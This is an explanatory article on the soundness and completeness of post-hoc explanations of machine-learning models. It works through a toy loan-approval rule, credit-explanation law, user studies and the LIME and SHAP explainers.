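# Soundness and completeness in post-hoc explanations of machine-learning models

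## What soundness and completeness mean, with a small model to test them on

A machine-learning model is a function that a computer has fitted to data. It turns an input, such as the details on a loan application, into an output, such as approval or refusal. In many modern systems, the calculation is too long for anyone to follow. An explanation is an account of the model's outputs that a person can read. It is sound to the extent that its claims about the model are true, and complete to the extent that it covers what the model does. A sound explanation may still leave out most of what the model does, and one that covers every case may get many of them wrong. Soundness and completeness together are usually called fidelity.

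Lending shows why soundness and completeness matter. In the United States, a creditor who turns down a loan application must tell the applicant the principal reasons. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines one American bank's proposal for calculating those reasons from a model. A stated reason that is false of the model leads the applicant to fix the wrong thing. A true reason can also mislead an applicant who assumes it is the only one.

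### Where an explanation comes from

The predictive model is the system whose outputs need explaining. An explainer is the procedure that explains them, and an explanation is what it produces. Usage varies, though. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 publications on how to evaluate explanations, uses "explanation" for the process and the Latin *explanans* for the product.

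Some models need no separate explainer. A linear regression computes a weighted sum of its inputs, and anyone can read off the weights. Sokol and Flach (2019), in *Explainability Fact Sheets*, call this kind of explanation ante-hoc, because the same model provides both the prediction and the explanation. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure that runs after training. One common procedure is to fit a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the predictive model either around a single input or everywhere, and show people the surrogate. Wherever the surrogate departs from the predictive model, the explanation is wrong, even if it is clear.

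Explainers also differ in what information they use about the model. A model-agnostic explainer only feeds inputs to the predictive model and records the outputs, so it can be applied to any model, including one whose owner keeps the details secret. A model-specific explainer uses the internal structure of one model or family of models, such as the branches of a decision tree. In *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Sokol and Flach (2021) warn that a model-agnostic explainer may not suit every model equally well, and that the way it works can produce explanations untrue to the model.

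Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one output, such as a lender's refusal of one applicant, while a global explanation covers the whole model, such as how the lender decides in general. Sokol and Flach place cohort explanations, which cover a subgroup of cases, between the two. People can use a global explanation to account for a single output, but Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek (2020), in *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care*, caution that it will be less accurate for that output than a local one.

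### A lender with sixteen possible applicants

Definitions of soundness and completeness are easier to judge against a model small enough to see whole. Suppose a lender records four yes-or-no facts about each applicant: whether they have a high income, a clean credit history, a home of their own and a guarantor. Its model approves people who have a clean history and who also have a high income or a guarantor, or both. Home ownership makes no difference. In symbols:

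approve = history AND (income OR guarantor)

Each applicant is a four-digit code, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, in the order income, history, home, guarantor. Applicant 1111 has all four and gets the loan. Applicant 0110 has a clean history and a home, but neither a high income nor a guarantor, and does not get it. Six of the sixteen possible applicants are approved.

| | No home, no guarantor | No home, guarantor | Home, no guarantor | Home, guarantor |
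|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low income, poor history | 0000 refused * | 0001 refused | 0010 refused * | 0011 refused * |
| Low income, clean history | 0100 refused | 0101 approved | 0110 refused * | 0111 approved |
| High income, poor history | 1000 refused | 1001 refused | 1010 refused | 1011 refused |
| High income, clean history | 1100 approved * | 1101 approved | 1110 approved | 1111 approved * |

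The function comes from *Efficient and Rigorous Model-Agnostic Explanations* (2025), a paper on explainers that work from samples of a model's behaviour. The four features have no names in the paper, and the loan story is only meant to make them easier to remember. The asterisks mark a sample from the same paper, in which applicants 0000, 0010, 0011 and 0110 are refused and 1100 and 1111 are approved.

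The sample matters because people who explain a real model rarely have a full table. Thirty yes-or-no features allow more than a billion different inputs, so a model-agnostic explainer can use only a few of them. The paper gives these six cases to a standard tree-learning program, which returns a decision tree that asks only about income. It approves applicants with a high income and refuses the rest. The tree gets all six cases right, but it disagrees with the lender on exactly two groups, both missing from the sample: people with a high income and a poor history, and people with a low income, a clean history and a guarantor.

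### Nothing but the truth, and the whole truth

Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, took the two terms from formal logic while studying how people make sense of a music recommender. In logic, a deductive system is sound if every statement it can derive is true, and complete if it can derive every true statement. By analogy, they call an explanation sound to the extent that each part of it is truthful about the underlying system ("nothing but the truth"), and complete to the extent that it describes all of that system ("the whole truth"). In their examples, an explanation loses soundness if it uses a set of rules to describe a recommender that adds up weights, and loses completeness if it shows only some of the similar listeners the recommender relies on.

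The analogy with logic is loose in one respect, because in logic each property either holds or fails, whereas Kulesza and colleagues treat both as matters of degree. Somebody therefore has to decide what to count. It is also unclear whether "all of the underlying system" means only the outputs or also the mechanism that produces them. Much of the later disagreement over completeness is about how to read that phrase.

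The lender example illustrates both faults. Written as a sentence, the one-question tree becomes "The lender approves everyone with a high income." This is unsound, because the lender refuses applicant 1000, who has a high income. Adding a condition gives "The lender approves everyone with a high income and a clean history." This is true, as the bottom row of the table shows, but it is incomplete, because it doesn't tell the reader that applicants 0101 and 0111 get their loans because they have a guarantor.

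It takes very little to turn the second fault into the first. "The lender approves *only* people with a high income and a clean history" is false. A reader who supplies the "only" without noticing ends up with a false belief on the strength of a true sentence, which is one reason to mark an incomplete explanation as incomplete. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) draws the line between the faults in the same place: dropping secondary factors reduces completeness and leaves fidelity alone, provided that what remains holds. (Fidelity in that paper means soundness only.)

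Both properties describe how well an explanation matches the model, not how well the model matches the world. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a survey of how researchers test explanations, separates the descriptive accuracy of an explanation from the predictive accuracy of the model for this reason. An explanation that correctly reports the lender's rule is sound even if the rule is a poor guide to who repays. Plausibility doesn't show that an explanation is sound either. "Owning a home improves your chances" sounds like something a lender would go by, but it is false of this one. Dembinsky and colleagues describe the same difficulty with heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that a model supposedly relied on. When the highlighted region looks odd, a viewer cannot tell whether the explainer has failed or the model really relies on that region.

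### Two later versions of the pair

Sokol and Flach made the definitions more practical. They define soundness as agreement with the predictive model, which one can check by comparing the model's outputs with a surrogate's. In their view, the question does not arise for ante-hoc explanations, because there is no second model to compare. They define completeness as how far an explanation generalises beyond the case that prompted it. Suppose applicant 1111 asks why they got the loan. "Anyone with your income and your clean history gets one" is true and also applies to 1100, 1101 and 1110. "Anyone who has all four things on our list gets one" is also true, but it is less complete because it applies to no other applicant. This definition suits local explanations well, because people given a reason for one decision often want to apply it to the next.

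In their later paper, Sokol and Flach describe completeness as generality and soundness as specificity. The first description fits, but the second fits less well because a vague claim can be true. For example, "credit history matters to this lender" is vague but sound.

Singh, Cyras and colleagues (2025), in *Correct Explanations and How to Define Them*, define soundness and completeness for three forms of explanation: feature importance, counterfactuals (statements of what would have changed the output) and rules. Their soundness stays close to the original, requiring that explanations correctly describe how the model behaves. Their completeness differs from the original in requiring that the explainer have an explanation for the model's output on any input. An explainer that gave all sixteen applicants the explanation "your credit history matters" would meet that requirement, even though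 it would give them no information about income or guarantors. Dembinsky and colleagues call nearly the same property coverage, but in work on rules that word means the share of cases to which a rule applies.

### Other things that go by the name of completeness

Under the stricter definition used by Markus and colleagues, an explanation is complete if it describes the entire dynamic of the model, so that a reader has enough information to compute the output for a given input. "High income and clean history means approval" is incomplete by this definition, because a reader cannot use it to compute the outcome for 0101. The lender's formula is complete, since it gives the outcome for all sixteen applicants. Markus and colleagues also note that Gilpin and colleagues had earlier used "completeness" to mean all of what Markus and colleagues call fidelity. A reader who misses this difference will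 mistake a claim by Gilpin and colleagues about both truth and coverage for a claim about coverage alone.

Work on feature attribution, which gives each input feature a number for its contribution to one output, has a completeness of its own. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced an attribution method called integrated gradients and stated as an axiom that the numbers must add up to the output for the input in question minus the output for a baseline input. For an image model the baseline might be a black picture. With *φᵢ* for the attribution to feature *i*, *f* for the model, *x* for the input and *x′* for the baseline, the requirement is

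Σ *φᵢ* = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x′*)

*Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) notes that the same property is also called efficiency in the context of sharing costs and gains. Attributions can have this property and still misdescribe a model, as the lender example shows. If an approval scores 1, a refusal scores 0, and applicant 0000 is the baseline, the four attributions for applicant 1111 must add up to 1. Giving the entire 1 to home ownership and 0 to the other three features satisfies this equation, but it is a very inaccurate account of the lender. No sensible method would produce those numbers, but the equation alone does not exclude them.

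In the logical branch of the field, *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers* (Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui, 2024) calls an explainer complete if it omits no valid explanation. A valid explanation is a set of the applicant's own feature values that is enough to settle the outcome. The paper distinguishes a version that checks this against a sample from a stronger one that checks it against every possible input. Under the stronger version, applicant 1111 has six valid explanations. A clean history with a high income is enough for approval, and so is a clean history with a guarantor. The other four add more feature values to one of these pairs, as in clean history, high income and a home. An explainer that leaves out any of the six is incomplete. This definition applies to a list of explanations, whereas Kulesza and colleagues were judging what a single explanation contains. Amgoud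 and colleagues have a separate axiom, called success, which requires that every question get at least one answer, and that is essentially what Singh and colleagues mean by completeness.

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* splits completeness in two. Reasoning-completeness is the extent to which an explanation describes the internal dynamic of the model, and output-completeness is the extent to which it accounts for the outputs. The lender could run its formula, or it could store the table and look each applicant up. Both programs would make the same sixteen decisions, and no amount of querying would tell them apart, so a model-agnostic explainer can aim only at output-completeness. The survey's test for output-completeness is whether the explanation agrees with the model's predictions, which is what Sokol and Flach use to measure soundness. The same number can therefore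 be reported as either completeness or soundness, depending on whose definitions an evaluator has adopted.

Neither the terms nor the measures are standardized yet. In November 2026, Shanklin and colleagues still found "completeness" and "fidelity" used as synonyms for faithfulness, and they proved that established measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Anyone comparing published results therefore has to check what each study measured.

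From here on, completeness means how much of the predictive model's behaviour an explanation describes, and soundness means whether that description is correct. Behaviour means the model's outputs for given inputs, unless its inner workings are explicitly under discussion. This definition of completeness follows Kulesza and colleagues but removes the ambiguity about whether inner workings count. An explanation that meets the standard set by Markus and colleagues is fully complete. Attributions that add up are called efficient. An explainer that returns at least one explanation for every input has success, in the sense used by Amgoud and colleagues, and one that lists every valid explanation is called exhaustive.

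By that usage, the lender's formula, which is the model itself, is perfectly sound and complete. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) makes the general point that an explanation with perfect fidelity and completeness would equal the original model, which would then not be a black box. The lender can give applicants such an explanation because its whole model fits on one line.

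## How much fidelity a purpose and a reader need

A full account of a model larger than the lender's is usually too long to read, so whoever chooses the explanation has to decide whether a false statement or an omission would do more harm. That depends on how the reader will use the explanation. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, a survey of mathematical definitions of explanation quality, contrast a loan applicant with a scientist studying a model that predicts how proteins interact. The applicant wants a list of things to change and will act on it, so everything on the list must matter to the model. For the scientist, a few irrelevant features do little harm, since someone who knows the field can discard them, but a missing feature may lead the scientist to miss a discovery.

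### Four purposes

Developers looking for a fault in a model can usually run it, so they can catch false statements quickly. Suppose the lender never meant to accept guarantors and its model learned to do so by accident. "The lender approves everyone with a high income" is false, but the developers can find that out by submitting applicant 1000 and seeing a refusal. "The lender approves everyone with a high income and a clean history" is true, but checking it won't reveal that the model accepts guarantors. Omissions therefore do more harm than false statements when developers are looking for faults. This difference shrinks as false statements multiply, because each one takes time to check, and an unchecked one may lead the developers to repair something that works.

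To show that a model discriminates, an auditor needs only one sound example of two applicants who differ only in a protected characteristic, such as sex or ethnic origin, and get different outcomes. To clear the model, the auditor has to know about every such pair. If home ownership is treated as the protected characteristic, the sixteen applicants form eight pairs that differ only in that respect. Both members of each pair get the same answer, so the lender passes. The true sentence about high incomes and clean histories covers only two of those pairs, and it would also be true of a lender that accepted guarantors for tenants and rejected them for homeowners.

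Auditors can't give up soundness in exchange, since the company they are examining may supply the explanation. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2023) describes work by Aïvodji and colleagues and by Lakkaraju and Bastani, who hid the unfairness of opaque models by explaining fair-looking, transparent imitations of them instead. Even a surrogate built in good faith can be more accurate for some groups than for others, which Subhash and colleagues regard as a possible fairness problem. The one-question tree, which approves everyone with a high income and refuses the rest, agrees with the lender on ten of the sixteen applicants. It agrees on six of the eight without a guarantor but only four of the eight with one. If young people rely on guarantors more than others do, the explanation is less accurate for them, which the overall figure does not show.

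Refused applicants usually cannot run the model, so they may discover that a reason was false only after acting on it. An explanation based on the one-question tree would give low income as the reason for refusing applicant 0000. If this person finds a better-paid job and applies again as 1000, the lender refuses again. Leaving out a reason often does less harm. If applicant 0110 hears only about income, this person gets a true reason and a remedy that works, and loses only the chance to look for a guarantor instead.

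For applicant 0000, however, an omission can be as harmful as a false statement. "Your credit history is poor" is true, but repairing the credit history turns 0000 into 0100, and the lender refuses 0100 too. Subhash and colleagues ask that the output change when someone acts on the listed features. For 0000, a list passes that test only if it includes the credit history and either income or a guarantor. An applicant therefore needs an explanation that is entirely sound and complete enough to cover one whole route to approval.

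The scientist's tolerance of false statements depends on being able to recognise them, which is difficult when they sound plausible. For example, an economist who trains a model on loan records to learn who repays might well believe an explanation that wrongly lists home ownership as a factor in the model's predictions. Putting completeness ahead of soundness makes sense when an experiment will test every candidate factor anyway, but much less sense when the explanation itself will be published as the finding.

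### What the law requires lenders to explain

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to give refused applicants the principal reasons for the refusal. The reasons must be specific, so it is not enough for a lender to cite its internal policies or say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. Lenders generally list at most four reasons.

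The rule mainly requires soundness, because a factor that played no part in the refusal cannot be a principal reason for it. It requires only partial completeness, since the lender may leave out minor reasons. But the lender has to weigh all the reasons to know which are minor, so its explainer must cover more of the model than the letter does. The reasons for refusing applicant 0000 are hard to rank. A poor credit history is enough for a refusal on its own, and so is having neither a high income nor a guarantor. The lender's formula does not make either one the principal reason, and the text of the regulation gives no method for ranking them. The wording of the rule also does not require the lender to tell applicants how they could be approved.

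A newer duty comes from *Article 86* of the European Union's AI Act, which gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation makes a decision about them based on output from a high-risk AI system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then clearly and meaningfully explain the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". The right applies only where other law does not already provide one. Credit assessment is among the high-risk uses, as the National Law Review notes.

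The article doesn't mention soundness, but an explanation that misdescribes the decision can hardly be meaningful. "Main elements" leaves room for omissions, as "principal reasons" does in the American rule. Unlike the American duty, however, the European one also covers the procedure around the model. A bank that explained the model's score to applicants perfectly, but didn't say whether a loan officer could overrule it, would have left out something the article requires. Neither duty requires an explanation that would let the applicant work out the model's decisions about other people.

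The European right, set out in Article 86 of the AI Act, applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date. The right depends on a system's being high-risk, however, and in July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules on classifying and controlling high-risk systems. For the category that includes credit assessment, those rules now apply from 2 December 2027. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives the same two dates. The amending regulation leaves Article 86 unchanged, but the right probably has little force until the classification rules apply, although the regulation doesn't address this point.

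Under the amended transitional rule, the Act covers high-risk systems already in use before the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A private bank that keeps its present credit model unchanged might therefore never owe its applicants an explanation under Article 86.

### A music recommender explained in four ways

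People can fail to take in even a faithful explanation. Kulesza and colleagues examined this by varying soundness and completeness separately. Their song recommender first compared a participant's five favourite artists with the habits of about 200,000 users of the music site Last.fm, found the 15 most similar listeners and collected artists from them. A set of 100 decision trees then voted on which songs by those artists the participant would like. Seventeen people aged 19 to 34, none with a background in computer science, each listened to up to eight recommended songs with paper explanations in front of them. After every song, a researcher asked why they thought the system had chosen it.

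The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. They varied soundness through the sheet that explained each song. The most sound version described the real set of 100 trees and printed four of them. For the less sound versions, the researchers trained a surrogate on the predictions of the 100 trees, using either one ordinary decision tree or a tree with a single feature, such as loudness. They varied completeness by showing 5, 10 or 15 of the similar listeners, and by including or withholding a confidence figure and a flow chart of the whole process.

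| Group | Basis of the song sheet | Similar listeners shown | Confidence figure | Flow chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High soundness, high completeness | the real 100 trees | 15 | yes | yes |
| Medium soundness, medium completeness | one tree | 10 | yes | no |
| High soundness, low completeness | the real 100 trees | 5 | no | no |
| Low soundness, high completeness | one single-feature tree | 15 | yes | yes |

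The researchers scored understanding by subtracting each person's incorrect statements about the recommender from the correct ones and converting the result to a scale from 0 to 10. The group with high soundness and high completeness had three of the four best scores, and most of the medium group scored near the bottom. The researchers had expected the medium group to do best and the fullest explanations to overwhelm people. Participants in the two high-completeness groups named an average of 5.5 features that the recommender used and 4.6 that it did not, compared with 4.3 and 6.3 in the other groups.

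Soundness helped much less by itself. The group with high soundness and low completeness had some of the worst scores. Participants in the two high-soundness groups averaged 7.0 information gaps (moments when they voiced uncertainty or wanted more detail), against 3.3 in the other groups. Kulesza and colleagues suspect that the complicated song sheets distracted participants from everything else. They point out that people in the high-soundness groups looked at the flow chart an average of 0.8 times, against 1.4 in the low-soundness group. But one of the two high-soundness groups never received a flow chart, which alone could explain the difference.

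Low soundness reduced trust. The three lowest trust ratings came from the group with the single-feature tree, one of whose members could not understand why the explanation kept going back to loudness. This group also doubted that its explanations were complete, although nobody in the study had a more complete one. Participants in general hardly distinguished soundness from completeness, and their ratings for accuracy and for coverage differed by an average of only 1.5 points on a 21-point scale. A designer who asks users whether an explanation seems complete may therefore be measuring whether it seems true. Oddly, the group that trusted its explanations least was also the most positive about whether they were worth the effort of reading.

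The study had seventeen participants in groups of four or five, far too few to establish the pattern it suggests. Kulesza and colleagues call it qualitative, and one unusual participant could change a group's average substantially. The design also leaves the cause of the pattern unclear. Only the two groups with the highest average scores had the flow chart, so the apparent benefit of completeness may come from one good diagram. The sheet based on the real trees was both more accurate and harder to read, so the effect of soundness can't be separated from that of complexity. The scoring also built in part of the penalty for unsoundness, because participants lost points if they believed the single-tree explanation and said that one tree had chosen the songs.

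When users find a full explanation too much work, Kulesza and colleagues advise designers to give up soundness before completeness. This suits their purpose of helping people correct a music recommender, whose worst mistake is a song the user dislikes, but it would be bad advice for a lender writing to applicant 0000.

### What readers add to a true explanation

Every participant in the music study assumed at some point that the recommender used information it did not have, such as the tone of the singer's voice, even though they all had a full list of its inputs. Xuan and colleagues studied a related habit, drawing conclusions an explanation does not support, in 200 British crowd workers, 79% of whom reported little or no knowledge of machine-learning algorithms. The researchers explained only transparent models, so every explanation was perfectly sound and any mistake had to come from the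 reader. About half the participants saw explanations of a decision tree, and the rest saw explanations of a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of features into a probability. Both models used measurements such as glucose level and body mass index to classify people as at high or low risk of a chronic disease.

Every participant saw four explanations in random order, each for a different disease:

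- the model itself, as a diagram or an equation
- a bar chart of how important each feature is to the model overall
- a map of how the prediction for one person changes as two features vary
- a counterfactual giving a small change that would alter one person's prediction

For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them. The bar chart, for example, shows how much a feature affects the prediction but not in which direction, so "cannot infer" was the right answer to the statement that a higher body mass index and insulin level would raise the predicted risk.

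On statements that the explanation settled, participants were right 85% of the time with the map, 68% with the bar chart, 53% with the counterfactual and 50% with the model itself. On statements that it left open, they did worse with all four. Their highest score was 39%, with the counterfactual, compared with 33% for guessing randomly among the three answers. Participants who did well on the settled statements did not do significantly better on the open ones than other participants. With the bar chart and the model itself, those who wrongly thought they could judge the open statement were more confident than those who recognized that they could not.

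The mistakes followed a pattern in which readers assumed that the two features in a map or a counterfactual were the most important ones, and that the first question in a decision tree was about its most important feature. The lender's applicants could easily do the same. Suppose applicant 0110 is told, truthfully, that a high income would have secured the loan, and concludes that income matters most to this lender. But the outcome changes in two of the eight pairs of applicants who differ only in income, compared with six of the eight pairs who differ only in credit history.

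Xuan and colleagues conclude that the explanations people find easiest to understand are also the most misleading. Their figures only partly support this. Readers were significantly better at seeing the limits of the counterfactual than those of the other three explanations, but neither the bar chart nor the map did significantly worse than the model itself, which participants found hard to understand. Readers may also have answered some of the open statements from general knowledge. Many people have heard that a high body mass index goes with diabetes, and may have marked that statement as true without misreading the chart. The low scores on all four explanations are harder to dismiss than the differences between them.

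This makes an omission more serious in a letter to a refused applicant. The writer can state what the explanation does not cover, but Xuan and colleagues doubt that anyone could list everything a reader might wrongly infer. They suggest pairing explanations that fill each other's gaps, such as a counterfactual and a chart of feature importance, though they did not test this. In the letter to applicant 0110, the pairing might take one more sentence: "A high income would have secured this loan, but credit history decides more of our cases than income does."

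## Where a model-agnostic explainer loses fidelity

The letter to applicant 0110 is easy to write because the lender's rule is visible. A model-agnostic explainer has to work without seeing the rule, and each stage of its work can introduce an error.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced one of the most widely used explainers of this kind, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME explains one output at a time. It looks for a surrogate that is both accurate near the input and simple:

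*ξ*(*x*) = argmin over *g* in *G* of [ *L*(*f*, *g*, *πₓ*) + *Ω*(*g*) ]

Here *x* is the input, *f* is the predictive model, *g* is a candidate surrogate, and *G* is the family of surrogates on offer, such as all weighted sums of the features. "Argmin" means the *g* that makes the bracket smallest, and *ξ*(*x*) is that winning surrogate, which serves as the explanation. *Ω*(*g*) is a penalty for complexity. In the original version it is zero for a surrogate that uses at most *K* features and infinite for any other, so *K* is a strict limit on length. *L* is the loss, which measures how badly the surrogate imitates the model:

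*L*(*f*, *g*, *πₓ*) = Σ *πₓ*(*z*) · (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z′*))²

The sum runs over altered copies of the input *x*. Each copy is written as *z* in the model's own format and as *z′* in readable features. The weight *πₓ*(*z*) shrinks as *z* gets further from *x*.

### From an applicant to an explanation

LIME first converts the input into features that people can read. A text classifier may work on long lists of numbers, but LIME describes a text by the words in it, and a photograph by patches of similar pixels that it can grey out. Later steps cannot recover anything lost in this conversion. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as retro. No list of patches can explain that model, because the tint covers the whole photograph.

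Translating a feature into a more readable form, such as a rounded number, can change an explanation even when the predicted class stays the same. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) trained a model on census data to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, then rounded people's ages before the model received them. In the coarsest version, everyone under about 41 counted as 29. The predicted class changed for only 5.8% of the 120 people tested. For 94%, the class stayed the same but the number that SHAP (an explainer described below) gave to age moved by more than chance variation would normally produce. Patel shows that these numbers were exactly what SHAP would give for a person of the rounded age. A 40-year-old's number therefore applies to a 29-year-old, and whoever chooses the readable features controls this error.

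Next, the explainer generates altered inputs, usually by changing features independently of one another, so some of the inputs are unrealistic. In *Constraint-Driven Explanations for Black Box ML Models*, Shrotri, Narodytska and colleagues (2022) explained a model that predicts which bank clients will take up a term deposit. When they excluded impossible clients, such as people whom the bank had never contacted but who had a date of last contact, two of the five most important features changed. A description of the model's outputs for impossible clients can be sound, but it is of little use to a real client. Patel cites work by Slack and colleagues showing that a biased model can be made to look harmless under LIME and SHAP if it behaves differently on unrealistic inputs. The user can control this step through the rule for generating inputs.

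The error comes from having too few queries, not from the queries themselves, since the model returns its true output each time. The one-question tree ("approve if income is high") scored six out of six on the sample but only ten out of sixteen overall. Bad luck is unlikely to explain the gap, because a tree chosen before drawing six of the sixteen applicants at random would get all six right only 2.6% of the time. The tree did so well on the sample because a program had fitted it to those same six cases.

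Small samples also make explanations unstable. Patel ran LIME repeatedly on the same people, using 5,000 altered inputs each time. The typical correlation between two rankings of the model's 12 features was 0.944, where 1 means an identical order. The top three features usually stayed the same, so the instability matters more to someone who reads the whole list. More queries reduce the instability but take more time and sometimes cost more money.

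LIME then weights the answers by closeness, using

*πₓ*(*z*) = exp(−*D*(*x*, *z*)² / *σ*²)

where *D* is a distance, exp is the exponential function and *σ* sets how quickly the weight falls off. The effect of *σ* is easy to see on applicant 1111. If it is so small that only this applicant and the four who differ in a single feature count, the best weighted sum gives history a weight of 1 and everything else 0. It fits all five cases perfectly. An applicant who read it would conclude that income and guarantors are irrelevant, which is true only as long as no more than one thing changes. If *σ* is large enough for all sixteen applicants to count almost equally, income and the guarantor both appear in the surrogate. Both surrogates are good fits to their own neighbourhoods, and nothing in the formula determines which neighbourhood the applicant had in mind.

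### A surrogate that gets every label right

With all sixteen applicants counted equally, an approval scored as 1 and a refusal as 0, the weighted sum with the smallest squared error is

score = −0.25 + 0.25 × income + 0.75 × history + 0 × home + 0.25 × guarantor

| Credit history | High income or guarantor | Applicants | Surrogate's score | Lender's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | both | 2 | 1.00 | approved |
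| Clean | one of them | 4 | 0.75 | approved |
| Clean | neither | 2 | 0.50 | refused |
| Poor | both | 2 | 0.25 | refused |
| Poor | one of them | 4 | 0.00 | refused |
| Poor | neither | 2 | −0.25 | refused |

The surrogate's squared errors in the scores add up to 1. Guessing the average, 0.375, for everyone would give a total of 3.75, so the surrogate explains 1 − 1/3.75, or 73%, of the variance. If it approves only scores above 0.5, it gets all sixteen decisions right. If it also approves scores of exactly 0.5, it wrongly approves 0100 and 0110 and gets fourteen right. A report could therefore describe the same surrogate as 73%, 88% or 100% faithful, depending on the measure and the cutoff.

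Even the version with a perfect record misdescribes the lender. Its weights imply that a guarantor always adds 0.25 of an approval. In fact, a guarantor turns a rejection into an approval for applicants with a clean history and a low income, and changes nothing for anyone else. Those applicants make up two of the eight pairs that differ only in having a guarantor, which is why the weight is 0.25. A weighted sum cannot express "or", so fixing the error requires a different family *G* rather than more queries. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the model is highly non-linear even close to the input, the family LIME searches may contain no faithful explanation.

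The weights also depend on which applicants are used to fit them, even when the lender's rule stays the same. Suppose people with a high income never bring a guarantor, and the explainer leaves out the four applicants who have both. The best weights for income and the guarantor then double to 0.5, and the weight for history falls to 0.67.

The fit can be looser than this on a real model. In Patel's census experiment, LIME's surrogates explained a median of 54.5% of the variance in the model's score near the person being explained, weighted by closeness, and a fifth of them explained less than half. A low figure means that the reported weights leave out much of how the score varies, though the labels can still be right, as the lender's surrogate showed.

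Finally, the explainer reports only part of the surrogate. If the limit *K* is 2, LIME has to drop either income or the guarantor, which have equal weights in the lender's surrogate. The software's tie-breaking rule or chance differences in the sample determine which one the applicant sees. If *K* were 3, the applicant would see both.

### Shapley values for applicant 1111

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, objected that LIME's loss, distance weights and complexity penalty are rules of thumb. They instead derived feature attributions from three conditions. The attributions must be efficient, meaning that they add up to the model's output minus a baseline. A feature that is missing from the input must get zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, regardless of the other features, its attribution must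 not fall. Only the Shapley values from game theory meet all three conditions, and the explainer based on them is called SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations).

The Shapley value of feature *i* is

*φᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (|*F*| − |*S*| − 1)! / |*F*|! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

*F* is the set of all features, and the sum runs over every group *S* of features that leaves out *i*, including the empty group. |*S*| and |*F*| are the numbers of features in *S* and *F*. For a whole number *n*, *n*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n*, and 0! is 1. *v*(*S*) is the model's average output when the features in *S* keep the applicant's values and the rest vary over the baseline, and *S* ∪ {*i*} is *S* with *i* added. The second bracket is therefore the change in average output from also fixing feature *i* when the features in *S* are already fixed. The first bracket is the share of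 all feature orderings in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*.

Take applicant 1111, with all sixteen applicants as an equally weighted baseline. With nothing fixed, the average output is 0.375. Fixing high income raises it to 0.5, since half of the applicants with high incomes have a clean history. Fixing a clean history instead raises it to 0.75. Home ownership never changes the average, so the six orderings of the other three features are enough:

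| Order in which features are fixed | Income adds | History adds | Guarantor adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| income, history, guarantor | 0.125 | 0.500 | 0 |
| income, guarantor, history | 0.125 | 0.500 | 0 |
| history, income, guarantor | 0.250 | 0.375 | 0 |
| history, guarantor, income | 0 | 0.375 | 0.250 |
| guarantor, income, history | 0 | 0.500 | 0.125 |
| guarantor, history, income | 0 | 0.500 | 0.125 |
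| **Average** | **0.083** | **0.458** | **0.083** |

The averages, together with 0 for home ownership, add up to 0.625, which is 1 − 0.375. These numbers have no sampling error and meet all of Lundberg and Lee's conditions.

The four attributions still leave out the most useful fact about this applicant, which is that income and the guarantor can replace each other. Suppose a second lender uses points instead, starting everyone at −1/4 and adding 1/6 for a high income, 11/12 for a clean history and 1/6 for a guarantor. Applicant 1111 scores 1, the average over all applicants is 0.375, and the Shapley values are the same as under the original rule. Under the points system, losing the guarantor always lowers the score by 1/6. Under the original rule, applicant 1111 would still be approved after losing either the guarantor or the high income, but would be refused after losing both. The attributions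 are efficient for both lenders, but they are not complete for either, because someone who sees only the attributions cannot tell which lender they are dealing with.

Adding interaction values, which measure how much two features do together beyond what they do separately, only partly solves this. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) gives two cases that also occur in the lender example. Among people with a clean history, a high income or a guarantor is enough for approval. For someone who has both, the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0.75 = −0.25, where the terms are the average outputs with both features fixed, with each one fixed alone, and with neither fixed. Among people without a guarantor, approval takes both a clean history and a high income. For applicant 1000, who has a high income but a poor history, the interaction between income and history is 0 − 0.5 − 0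 + 0.25, which is also −0.25. The two values are the same even though income is unnecessary in the first case, because the guarantor is already enough, and would matter in the second if the history were clean.

Oh tested whether a label such as "redundant" or "gated" (switched off by another feature) could supply the missing information. On models trained on data from known formulas, interaction values combined with a feature's own effect never distinguished those two cases. Oh's labels, which also account for what the remaining features achieve without that feature, identified them correctly 74% and 76% of the time. On real data, between 45% and 57% of pairs of features with nearly equal SHAP values got different labels. Oh also got good results by computing the labels from Shapley quantities, so SHAP can provide this information, although the usual bar chart doesn't show it.

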